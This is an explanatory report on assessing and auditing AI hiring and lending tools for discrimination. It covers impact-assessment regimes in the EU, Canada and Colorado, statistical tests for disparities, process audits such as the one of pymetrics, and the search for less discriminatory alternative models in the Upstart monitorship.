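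None of the providers and deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. In its press release, FRA (2025) describes providers as generally aware of privacy and discrimination but often unaware of other rights. For example, providers of tools that assess children's reading often failed to consider how the tools might affect the right to education.

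Article 27 did not yet apply, so the interviewees were not breaking it, and many were waiting for guidance. There were too few interviews to establish how common good practice is across Europe, but they are consistent with what Boufaied and colleagues heard from practitioners, who seldom measured fairness explicitly. Organisations that start from this position will probably give general answers to an open question about "risks of harm".

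Many providers also relied on human oversight to reduce risk, although the people overseeing a system may trust it too much or miss its mistakes. Article 27 requires a description of human oversight. In Amsterdam, where the caseworkers were themselves biased, the description would have needed figures on them as well as on the system.

### Two voluntary methods

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is an international guidance standard on assessing how AI systems affect individuals and society. Under its guidance, an organisation should decide when to assess a system, who is responsible, who approves the result and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer study. It should also document the system's purpose, data, model and setting, the people affected, and the likely benefits and harms, including those that concern fairness and discrimination.

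The standard covers more of an organisation's decision-making than Article 27 does, but mostly decisions about the assessment itself. For example, an employer can use a threshold for sensitive uses to decide that a hiring tool needs a thorough assessment, but not to decide whether an impact ratio of 0.875 is good enough. Because the standard gives guidance and sets no requirements, an organisation can choose how much of it to follow.

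HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. The team doing the assessment first studies the system's context and makes an initial judgement of whether AI is an appropriate solution at all. It then consults the people affected, assesses the risks, and plans how to reduce them and provide remedies. It repeats the work as circumstances change. The initial judgement and the consultation make HUDERIA closer than Article 27 to the process Curto and Comim proposed.

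To assess a risk under HUDERIA, the team considers how serious the harm is, how likely it is, how many people it affects and whether they can recover from it. For the hiring tool, one obvious harm is that a qualified applicant loses the chance of an interview. Version A does this to 88 qualified women and 150 qualified men, and version B to 84 women and 158 men. Version B therefore harms slightly more people, 242 against 238, although it almost closes the gap in true positive rates. Because counting the people harmed can miss an improvement in how evenly the harm is distributed, the team also needs to choose a metric for comparing groups and apply it.

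### How Canada turns answers into a score

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal departments that fully or partly automate administrative decisions. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete it before using a system, update it when the system's functions or scope change, and publish the results.

Most of the questions are multiple choice, and each scored answer earns points. One set measures risk: why the department wants to automate, whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. The other set measures mitigation, such as consultation, data quality and procedures for appeal. The department's risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, give its raw score. If it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from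 the raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score determines the impact level:

| Final score | Impact level | Who may make the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I: little or no impact | The system, without direct human involvement |
| 26–50% | II: moderate | The system, without direct human involvement |
| 51–75% | III: high | A human must make the final decision |
| 76–100% | IV: very high | A human must make the final decision |

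Suppose a federal department wants to use the hiring tool and its answers produce a raw score of 56%, which is level III. If its mitigation score is 79%, the tool stays at level III. If one more favourable answer raises the mitigation score to 80%, the final score drops to 47.6% (56% × 0.85), which is level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. Departments near a boundary therefore have a strong reason to answer the mitigation questions generously.

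The questionnaire includes questions about fairness, such as whether a department will have a documented process for testing data for bias, and whether it will study how the data represent people of different sexes and backgrounds. The department earns points for having the process, whatever the tests show. Versions A and B would receive the same score unless the department changed its own estimate of the harm. The directive separately requires departments to test for unintended bias before launch, but lets them decide how large a bias is acceptable.

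A single score also lets a low risk in one area offset a high risk in another. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for EU-funded researchers that is not official EU guidance, avoids this. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. If an assessor rated four rights from 1 to 4 and gave non-discrimination a 4 and the other three a 1, the average would be a reassuring 1.75, but separate ratings would still show the serious risk. The Canadian method has the advantage that the risk level automatically triggers specific duties, so a department that records a high risk has to act on it.

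### Colorado's law, enacted and repealed

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to enact broad duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, lending, housing and health care. Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Unlike Article 27, the law covered private employers, though most with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

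Its assessment dealt with discrimination more directly than the EU's does. The employer would have had to analyse whether the hiring tool posed known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact, and describe what it had done about them. It would also have had to list the metrics it used to evaluate the tool's performance, though it could have listed accuracy alone, and explain how it monitored the tool after launch. The attorney general, but not the public, could have demanded the assessment.

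Supporters, among them consumer and civil-rights groups, argued that a rejected applicant cannot see how a hidden system treated other applicants. Only the companies have that information, and they may never examine it unless they are required to. The law also rewarded deployers that met its requirements by presuming they had taken reasonable care, though the state could rebut that presumption.

Critics argued that the law was vague and costly, especially for small companies, and that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, objecting that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. However, federal employment law has long allowed claims over practices that disadvantage a group without intent. In December 2025 the White House added in an executive order that the law might force AI models to produce false results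 to avoid differences between groups. The hiring tool shows this kind of trade-off. Version B has a higher impact ratio than version A, but classifies 71% of applicants correctly instead of 72%. But Colorado required reasonable care rather than equal results, and one percentage point is a small loss of accuracy for the rise in the impact ratio.

In 2025 Colorado's legislators failed to agree on a revision of the law and postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they repealed the annual assessments and replaced the law with one based on disclosures. No company ever had to file an assessment, so Colorado offers no evidence on whether compulsory assessments reduce discrimination.

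### Do assessments become form-filling?

The organisation that wants to use a system usually writes the impact assessment itself, and has an interest in finding the risks acceptable. Riehle (2026), in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, summarises FRA's conclusion that self-assessments are often insufficient, partly because organisations know too little and may do only the minimum. The hospital's vague but truthful answer shows how little that minimum could be. Defenders of impact assessments propose publication, outside review and consultation as safeguards.

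Publishing an impact assessment lets outsiders compare what an organisation promised with what happened, but only if the document contains something they can check. A promise to suspend a tool if its impact ratio falls below 0.8 in any quarter is easy to check against the figures, whereas "We monitor the tool for bias" is almost impossible to prove wrong. Canada publishes its departments' results. In the EU, public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in a database that is mostly open to the public, but private banks and insurers don't have to.

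Outside review can catch a weak answer before the system causes harm. From level II upwards, Canadian departments must have at least one qualified expert review the system. They choose the expert, who may work in government or be a paid contractor. EU deployers must send their results to the regulator but need no approval before they start. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the regulator for the documents. FRA argues that self-assessment works only when independent, well-resourced bodies with expertise in fundamental rights oversee it. It is uncertain whether the EU will have such bodies, since delays in setting up national authorities were one reason for postponing the rules.

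Consultation brings in knowledge that the developers lack. Parents on benefits, for example, might have asked how Amsterdam's model treated full-time parents, which the city had not checked. But, like the city's Participation Council, they could not have made the city act on the answer.

Deployers who want to do more than the minimum can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide divides the work into five phases and includes its own questionnaire. It is written mainly for public authorities and draws on international human rights standards as well as the AI Act.

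A deployer can record its fairness decisions under the existing headings of Article 27. Under affected groups, the hospital could write that it compares men with women, and also women of different ethnic backgrounds, because its staff association asked for this. Under risks, it could report that version B shortlists 24.5% of women and 28% of men, that it accepts no impact ratio below 0.8, and that a smaller share of shortlisted women than of shortlisted men are now qualified. Under measures, it could name the director who must suspend the tool if the ratio falls below that limit. These additions would take about a page and give an auditor specific claims to test.

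## How does an auditor test a system's outcomes for unfairness?

Suppose the public hospital states in its impact assessment that version B shortlists 24.5% of women and 28% of men. To check the claim and find out whether the gap matters, an auditor has to decide which part of the hiring process to examine, get access to it, and obtain data on which groups applicants belong to. The auditor then chooses the groups to compare and the metric, and tests whether chance could explain the difference. It is best to settle these choices, like the tolerated gap, before seeing any results.

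### Where the audit starts and ends

A hiring tool is one step in a longer process, and an auditor who looks only at one step can miss a disparity that arises at another. Barcelona Activa, the public employment agency that Galdón-Clavell audited, handles each vacancy in seven stages, from the employer's request to the employer's final choice. In between, an analyst chooses search terms and filters, searches the commercial platform TalentClue and picks a shortlist from the profiles it returns.

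Galdón-Clavell compared groups wherever records existed, then repeated the comparisons within sectors, salary bands, contract types, education levels and age groups. The gender gaps in shortlisting were concentrated in full-time and better-paid jobs. In part-time and low-paid jobs, women were shortlisted at a slightly higher rate than men. The agency also matched women to lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors, and significantly lower in 12.

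The data contained nothing on qualifications, skills or experience, so these gaps do not prove that analysts treated equally qualified women worse. Comparing men and women within each sector rules out one innocent explanation, that women were looking for work in lower-paid sectors, but it cannot rule out differences in experience.

The audit also compared the agency's candidates with the city's workforce. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of that workforce, but none appeared in the data at any stage. An auditor who calculated only selection rates would have missed this, since a group with no candidates has no selection rate. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed them from the data. The hiring tool's 1,000 applications have the same limitation, because they leave out any women the job advertisement discouraged from applying.

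### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | Submit test applications and compare the results | Who really applies, which cut-off the employer uses, and what recruiters do with the list |
| Records of real use | Calculate selection rates for real applicants, at each recorded stage and over time | Why a gap arose, and what a different version would have done |
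| Full access to model and data | Rerun real applications on altered versions, check the training data for proxies, and look for a less discriminatory alternative | What recruiters do, unless the auditor also has records of use |

As Galdón-Clavell recounts, Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than access to outputs. Auditors also need to inspect the model itself and to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how an organisation developed the system and uses it. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell had five years of records but could not see TalentClue's matching and ranking rules, which the vendor had not disclosed to the agency either. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used. The audit could therefore measure a gap in shortlisting but could not establish whether the platform, the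 analysts or the pool of candidates caused it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed records of about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The access was unusually good, as the records covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers and the vendor had no right to edit or veto the findings. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than one would expect if outcomes were independent across positions. An auditor who had only one employer's records, or who compared only group averages, could not have found this pattern.

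Because the software always gives the same result for the same input, the vendor could also rerun a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 applicants with usable results. But the researchers did not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. Full access would have helped them find out. It also lets auditors calculate which features influenced a score, although such explanations can mislead.

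### Why auditors need data on protected traits

A tool can disadvantage women without using sex as an input, for example by marking down career breaks. To detect this, an auditor has to know which applicants are women. Such data are often incomplete. In the Barcelona data, 24% of records had no gender recorded, and about 60% of pymetrics applicants had no race recorded. If applicants with missing data fared differently from the others, the measured ratio will be wrong, and the auditor can at best calculate how wrong it could be.

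EU privacy law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so the hospital can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. Comparing women of different ethnic backgrounds requires a further legal basis. The European Union provided one in Article 4a of the amended AI Act, which replaces a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Those providers may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, as the Act requires them to do. Deployers, and providers of other systems, may now also use it to look for bias that is likely to cause unlawful discrimination or to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. All of them must meet six conditions:

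- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit re-use of the data and keep it secure, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access;
- no other party receives the data or has access to it;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
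- its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for the processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The resulting conditions protect applicants but complicate independent audits. If no other party may have access to the data, an outside auditor may have to write the analysis, let the hospital run it, and receive only the counts. The auditor then needs to confirm that the hospital used the complete data. Deleting the data also prevents a later auditor from repeating the calculation, unless the hospital keeps counts that identify nobody. Even with Article 4a, an audit will lack any data that applicants declined to give.

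The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, has proposed abolishing the reports in which employers describe the demographic make-up of their workforce (EEOC, 2026). Those reports cover employees and not applicants, so outcome audits do not depend on them, but employers would have one less reason to keep demographic records.

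### Combined groups and small numbers

An audit that compares all men with all women can miss harm to a smaller, intersectional group, which combines two or more traits such as sex and age. In Barcelona, the shortlisting rate for women aged 16 to 25 was 94% of the rate for men their age. Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of the women and 13.3% of the men, so the women's rate was just under 80% of the men's.

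Each added trait leaves fewer people in each group, so a single applicant can determine whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose 20 of the 400 women who applied to the hospital belong to one ethnic minority. If version B shortlists four of them, their selection rate is 20% and their impact ratio, relative to men, is 0.71, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Shortlisting one more raises the ratio to 0.89, and the tool passes for this group.

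Small groups can provide evidence when the gap is large. The Barcelona data contained 285 entries for people who recorded their gender as non-binary or other. Analysts shortlisted ten of them (3.5%), compared with 11.9% of men. At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted about 34. Galdón-Clavell used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, and found that chance was very unlikely to explain the gap.

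The agency also forwarded none of the 285 to employers, but this is much weaker evidence because forwarding was rare for everyone. The agency forwarded about 0.5% of Spanish candidates. At that rate, one would expect it to forward one or two people out of 285, and none about 23% of the time.

Group sizes also help auditors find errors. Galdón-Clavell reports that there were 242 candidates from outside the EU and that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them. These figures cannot both be right, because forwarding even one of the 242 would give a rate of 0.4%. Galdón-Clavell treats the results by country of origin as indicative only, and this inconsistency is a further reason for caution.

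### Could chance explain the gap?

Auditors commonly answer this question with a two-proportion z-test. If the selection rates are p₁ and p₂ and the group sizes are n₁ and n₂, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate of both groups together. The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the groups had the same underlying rate. A z of 1.96 or more in either direction would then arise less than 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for calling a gap statistically significant.

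Version A shortlists 264 of 1,000 applicants, so p is 0.264. The bottom of the fraction is √[0.264 × 0.736 × (1/600 + 1/400)], or 0.0285. Dividing the gap of 0.09 by 0.0285 gives a z of about 3.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 500 times. The table below shows the same calculation for other cases, with a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of underlying impact ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data.

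| Case | Men, women | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 600, 400 | 30%, 21% | 0.70 | 3.2 | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| Version A, a tenth as many applicants | 60, 40 | 30%, 21% | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.34 to 1.43 |
| Version B | 600, 400 | 28%, 24.5% | 0.875 | 1.2 | 0.71 to 1.08 |
| Version B, ten times as many applicants | 6,000, 4,000 | 28%, 24.5% | 0.875 | 3.9 | 0.82 to 0.94 |

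The four-fifths rule and the significance test can disagree because the impact ratio measures the size of a gap, while z also depends on the number of applicants. Version A would fail the rule without a significant gap if it had a tenth as many applicants, and version B would pass despite a significant gap if it had ten times as many. The gap in Barcelona's highest-paid jobs also passed the rule but was significant. The ratio was 0.829, and chance would have produced so large a gap less than once in 1,000 times.

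Bommasani and colleagues follow US guidance and find adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Of the four cases, only version A with all its applicants meets both conditions. Its interval still extends to 0.88, so the auditor can be confident that women's underlying rate is lower than men's, but not that it is less than four-fifths of men's. Version B's low z does not show that it treats the groups equally, because its data are compatible with a ratio as low as 0.71.

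The result also depends on the metric. Version A shortlists 50% of the qualified men and 45% of the qualified women, which gives a z of only about 1.0. An auditor who compared these true positive rates would report no significant gap in the same tool, partly because only 460 of the applicants are qualified.

The test assumes that the applicants are a sample of the people who might have applied. An auditor who only wants to know what happened to these 1,000 people can report the gap of nine percentage points without a test. The test also assumes that each record is independent of the others. Each Barcelona record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times, and treating those records as independent will usually make the result look more certain than it is.

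### One ratio for all jobs, or one for each

Pooling results from different jobs can hide adverse impact. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The vendor's researchers had earlier found nothing in pooled results that would prompt scrutiny under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. For Black applicants, 136 of 772 positions (17.6%) had both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap in recommendation rates.

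Some of these could be false alarms, because hundreds of tests will produce some significant gaps by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values (the probabilities of gaps at least this large arising by chance) from smallest to largest, and compares the smallest with 5% ÷ 772, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. It then flags the last result in the ranking whose p-value is below its limit, along with every result ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions at or below 5%.

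After the correction, 10.6% of positions still had adverse impact against Black applicants, and 25.9% of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much legally, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single position.

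Pooling can also create a gap that exists at no individual job. The hiring tool's totals are compatible with either pattern, depending on how applicants divide between two vacancies:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version B, gap hidden by pooling** | | | |
| Vacancy 1 | 108 of 300 | 48 of 200 | 0.67 |
| Vacancy 2 | 60 of 300 | 50 of 200 | 1.25 |
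| Both | 168 of 600 | 98 of 400 | 0.875 |
| **Version A, gap created by pooling** | | | |
| Vacancy 1 | 162 of 450 | 54 of 150 | 1.00 |
| Vacancy 2 | 18 of 150 | 30 of 250 | 1.00 |
| Both | 180 of 600 | 84 of 400 | 0.70 |

In the version A example, the tool treats men and women alike at each vacancy, but the pooled results show a gap because most women apply for the more competitive one. The tool is not responsible for this gap if women chose that vacancy freely, but if the employer or a platform steered them towards it, the position-level ratios do not show the problem. An auditor should report both the pooled and position-level ratios, along with the number of applicants for each position.

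### Changing one attribute at a time

An auditor with access only to outputs can run paired tests, submitting two applications that are identical except for one attribute. For the CV-screening tool, the auditor could rerun the women's applications with men's names. If the tool always gives the same result for the same input, any change in the result must come from the name.

Tools built on language models often give different answers to the same request, so the auditor also has to measure that noise. In *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), four models made 7,909 decisions about invented people in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile came in six versions, with names suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In an early draft, the researchers compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two identical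 runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias.

That comparison was unfair, because the highest and lowest of six random scores lie further apart on average than two random scores do. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap is 2.25 times as large, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent bias. With a corrected method, the researchers found small differences in four of the hiring tests, between 0.16 and 0.31 of a standard deviation of the noise. Names suggesting White men scored lowest, the opposite of what such audits usually find. Impact ratios have the same problem, because an auditor who compares many groups with the highest-scoring one will find larger gaps by chance than an auditor who compares only two groups.

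Names also signal social class, so an auditor cannot attribute a paired test's result to race alone. The test applications also have to be realistic. Karvonen and Marks, as recounted by Morla and colleagues, found that instructions to avoid bias worked on simplified applications but not on ones with realistic detail.

Paired tests can also miss a disparity. If version A ignores names but marks applicants down for career breaks, changing the name won't affect the result, even though the tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women. The auditor would also have to vary the career break, and would need records of real use to know how many more women than men have one.

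### When several suppliers share the system

An auditor may find a clear disparity without being able to tell who caused it. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and three laws but took no new measurements. They argue that a program that extracts information from CVs, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off score can each appear unbiased alone but discriminate when used together.

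Suppose a vendor's ranking gives men and women the same average score of 50, but men's scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 12 against 10. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, half of each group scores above 50, so the vendor finds no gap at that cut-off. An employer that wants a shorter list sets the cut-off at 60. About 20.2% of the men and 15.9% of the women score above it, so women's selection rate is 0.78 times men's. Women are selected less often even though the vendor can truthfully report equal average scores and the employer applied the same cut-off to everyone.

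Sharma and Molamohammadi also point out that the party with the legal duty to correct a disparity may lack the technical means to do so. An employer usually cannot change a vendor's model, and the vendor cannot change the employer's settings. They also claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the parties cooperated. This seems too strong for detecting a disparity, since Galdón-Clavell measured gaps across the hiring process without access to the vendor's rules.

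Assigning responsibility is harder. In the example, either lowering the cut-off or equalising the spread of scores would remove the gap, so an auditor cannot tell from the numbers alone which party is at fault. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing components separately and together, recording the software version and cut-off used for every decision, and agreeing by contract who must correct what. An auditor could then at least use the records to establish whether a gap appeared after a vendor's update or after the employer changed its settings.

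### From a disparity to discrimination

Neither a ratio below 0.8 nor a significant z proves unlawful discrimination. Under Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, a disparity can start a case, but the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. EU law similarly allows an employer to justify a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold. Passing both tests is also not a defence for an employer that rejects a woman because of her sex.

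The four-fifths rule has also lost official support in the United States. It comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July, with limited effect on private employers. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

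Former agency leaders dispute the Justice Department's reasoning. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated disparate impact law as enforceable alongside the ban on intentional discrimination. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal it. Auditors can still use 0.8 as a benchmark, but they now have more reason to explain that choice and to report the rates, group sizes and intervals behind the ratio.

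## How does an auditor test the fairness decisions themselves?

A process audit can show the public hospital's board who chose version B, what else the developers tried, and whether version B is the version now screening applicants. An outcome audit can confirm the selection rates that the hospital reports for version B, but it cannot establish these facts. In a process audit, which is a form of compliance evaluation, the auditor takes a stated requirement, gathers evidence, runs a test that the organisation could fail, and records a finding.

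An auditor needs a specific requirement to test a fairness decision against, whether it comes from a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy. Without one, the auditor can only give an opinion. An auditor can test "The personnel director approves each new version in writing before anyone uses it" by comparing the date of approval with the date of first use, but "The hospital takes fairness seriously" is too vague to test. Where an organisation has no written fairness requirements, as some of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees reported, the auditor has to agree on criteria before starting or report the lack of requirements as the main finding.

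### What to ask about each decision

The auditor asks the same five questions about every fairness decision:

- Who had the authority to make it, and did that person make it?
- Which alternatives did they examine?
- What reason did they give at the time?
- Does the deployed system match the decision?
- When monitoring revealed a problem, did anyone act?

Reasons that the team wrote down before launch are better evidence than reasons it supplies after a complaint. The details depend on the decision:

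| Decision | Alternatives and reasons | Match with the running system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Did the team consider leaving the work to recruiters? | Does the hospital use the tool only for the jobs it approved? |
| Groups | Why compare all women with all men, and not also older women with older men? | Do the monitoring reports cover the groups the team chose? |
| Metric | Which other metrics did the team calculate, and why did it prefer this one? | Does the code calculate the metric as the policy defines it? |
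| Tolerated gap | Did the team set the limit before it saw any results? | Did any version go live with a larger gap? |
| Correction | Which other models did the team try, and how accurate was each? | Does the corrected version screen the applicants? |
| Monitoring | Why this interval, and why this trigger for a review? | What happened each time the figures reached the trigger? |
| Who decides | Could anyone overrule the decision-maker? | Did the authorised person decide before launch? |

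Interviews alone are weak evidence, because staff tend to describe the process as they intended it to work. An auditor can instead trace one decision from the minutes through the code to the logs, which would show whether anyone carried it out. It also helps to pick a setting in the running system and ask who approved it. This can expose unapproved changes, such as a technician raising a cut-off score to shorten the list.

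### One finding, worked through

Suppose the hospital's file contains the personnel director's approval of version B, dated 3 March. The auditor compares it with the tool's log:

| Step | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The hospital uses only the version that the director has approved |
| Evidence | The approval of 3 March, and the log of the 1,000 applications received since |
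| Test | Compare the version number in each log entry with the approved one, then rerun the applications on both versions |
| Finding | The hospital does not meet the requirement. All 1,000 entries carry version A's number, and the logged shortlist of 180 men and 84 women is the one version A produces |

Version A shortlists 264 people and version B 266, so the length of the shortlist would not have exposed the error. The auditor reruns the applications rather than relying on the version number, which somebody may have forgotten to update. A small sample may not be enough, because the two versions could give different results for as few as 26 of the 1,000 applicants, and a random sample of 50 would then miss all 26 about one time in four.

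The same evidence leads to a second finding, that the director should have suspended the tool. The hospital's policy requires the director to do so if the tool's impact ratio falls below 0.8, and the ratio in the live log is 0.70. The director had no way of knowing this because the latest quarterly report gives the ratio as 0.875, which staff calculated from the developers' test results.

The auditor reports these facts without guessing whether someone reversed the update on purpose or never installed it. The rerun also shows which women version B would have shortlisted, so the hospital can reconsider their applications.

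### Checking a vendor's promise: pymetrics

The vendor pymetrics promised clients that every model it released for its game-based hiring tests would satisfy the four-fifths rule. In summer 2020, researchers from Northeastern University audited the process meant to ensure this. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the five questions they asked. Does the code calculate impact ratios correctly? Do the models use demographic data as an input? Could a client get a biased model past the tests by supplying manipulated data? Do safeguards catch human error and misconduct? Could the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the results?

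Pymetrics gave the auditors internal manuals, source code, and the working files from seven client projects, including the full data for one. Because the company chose the files, the auditors had to assume good faith. They then watched a company data scientist build and release a model, to check whether the files matched what the company did in practice.

The code calculated the ratios correctly, the models used no demographic inputs, and the auditors failed to sneak a biased model through. However, they found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. Players from some groups had more missing results than others. The company filled the gaps with the median for all players, but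 other ways of filling them made little difference to the impact ratios.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. They reported no changes to the software as a result of the audit, and the company planned to send their report to its clients.

The audit showed that pymetrics did what it said it did, but not that its fairness decisions were good. The company and the auditors agreed in advance that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, or test combined groups such as Black women. The auditors also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or how pymetrics rechecked its models after release.

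These limits help explain why Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black applicants in some of the positions that used pymetrics. The 2020 audit covered tests that pymetrics ran before release on a reference group of past players. Wilson and colleagues had warned that this group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, so an employer could learn little about its own applicants from the passing result alone.

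### Why a less discriminatory alternative may exist

A US disparate-impact case can depend on whether the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory practice was available. For an AI system, that practice is often another model.

Such a model can be as accurate as Version A, because accuracy depends on how many errors a model makes, not on whom they affect. Version A is wrong about 280 of the 1,000 applicants. Another model might shortlist 171 men, 144 of them qualified, and 93 women, 78 of them qualified. Like Version A, it would be wrong about 280 people and shortlist 222 qualified people, but its impact ratio would be 0.82 instead of 0.70.

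Many different models can be about equally accurate, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) cites evidence that these models can differ in how they treat demographic groups. But Chien and colleagues write that developers have no efficient way to find a fairer one using the data they have. Training a single model with a fairness constraint may reduce accuracy, and searching through many models takes a lot of computing power and may still miss the best one.

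### How a search works: Upstart

The fullest public account of such a search concerns Upstart, a US lending platform. Its model uses data including where borrowers studied to predict whether they will default or repay early. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of some institutions serving Black and Hispanic students more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. The company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, then agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model.

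Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of its four reports, sets out the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Compare approval rates. Start a search if a group's impact ratio is below 0.90 and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.
2. Try many combinations of the model's input variables, and many of the settings that govern its training.
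3. Retrain the model each time, and record its error and the disparity it produces.
4. Reject any model that creates a serious disparity for another group, significantly worsens an existing one, or predicts meaningfully less accurately for some groups.
5. Among the rest, look for the largest reduction in disparity at an acceptable loss of accuracy.

The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, so the monitor ran the search. It did not have the source code, which the agreement allowed Upstart to withhold, but it had enough loan data and technical information to train alternative models. Two of them show how much depends on the fifth step:

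| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's own model predicts borrowers' behaviour perfectly. The monitor's tests suggested that the model overestimates defaults, so the true losses could be smaller.

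### How much accuracy may an alternative lose?

Under US lending rules, a practice may be unlawful if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Relman Colfax found no court or agency that had expressed this standard as a number, so it derived one from the uncertainty in Upstart's model.

Upstart tests a model by dividing its loan data into parts, training the model on all but one part and measuring its error on the part left out. It repeats this for every part, then averages the errors. With five parts, the standard error of the average was 10 points, so on similar new data the average would land within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it launched the model, so it could not reasonably call an alternative inadequate for being up to 10 points worse. By this standard,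 Model 2 was acceptable and Model 4 was not.

The monitor also compared a similar pair of models on loans from a later period. On data from the same years as the training data, the less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse, but on the later loans it was 0.4 points worse. The monitor treated this result with caution because it had used some of the later data to choose the variables.

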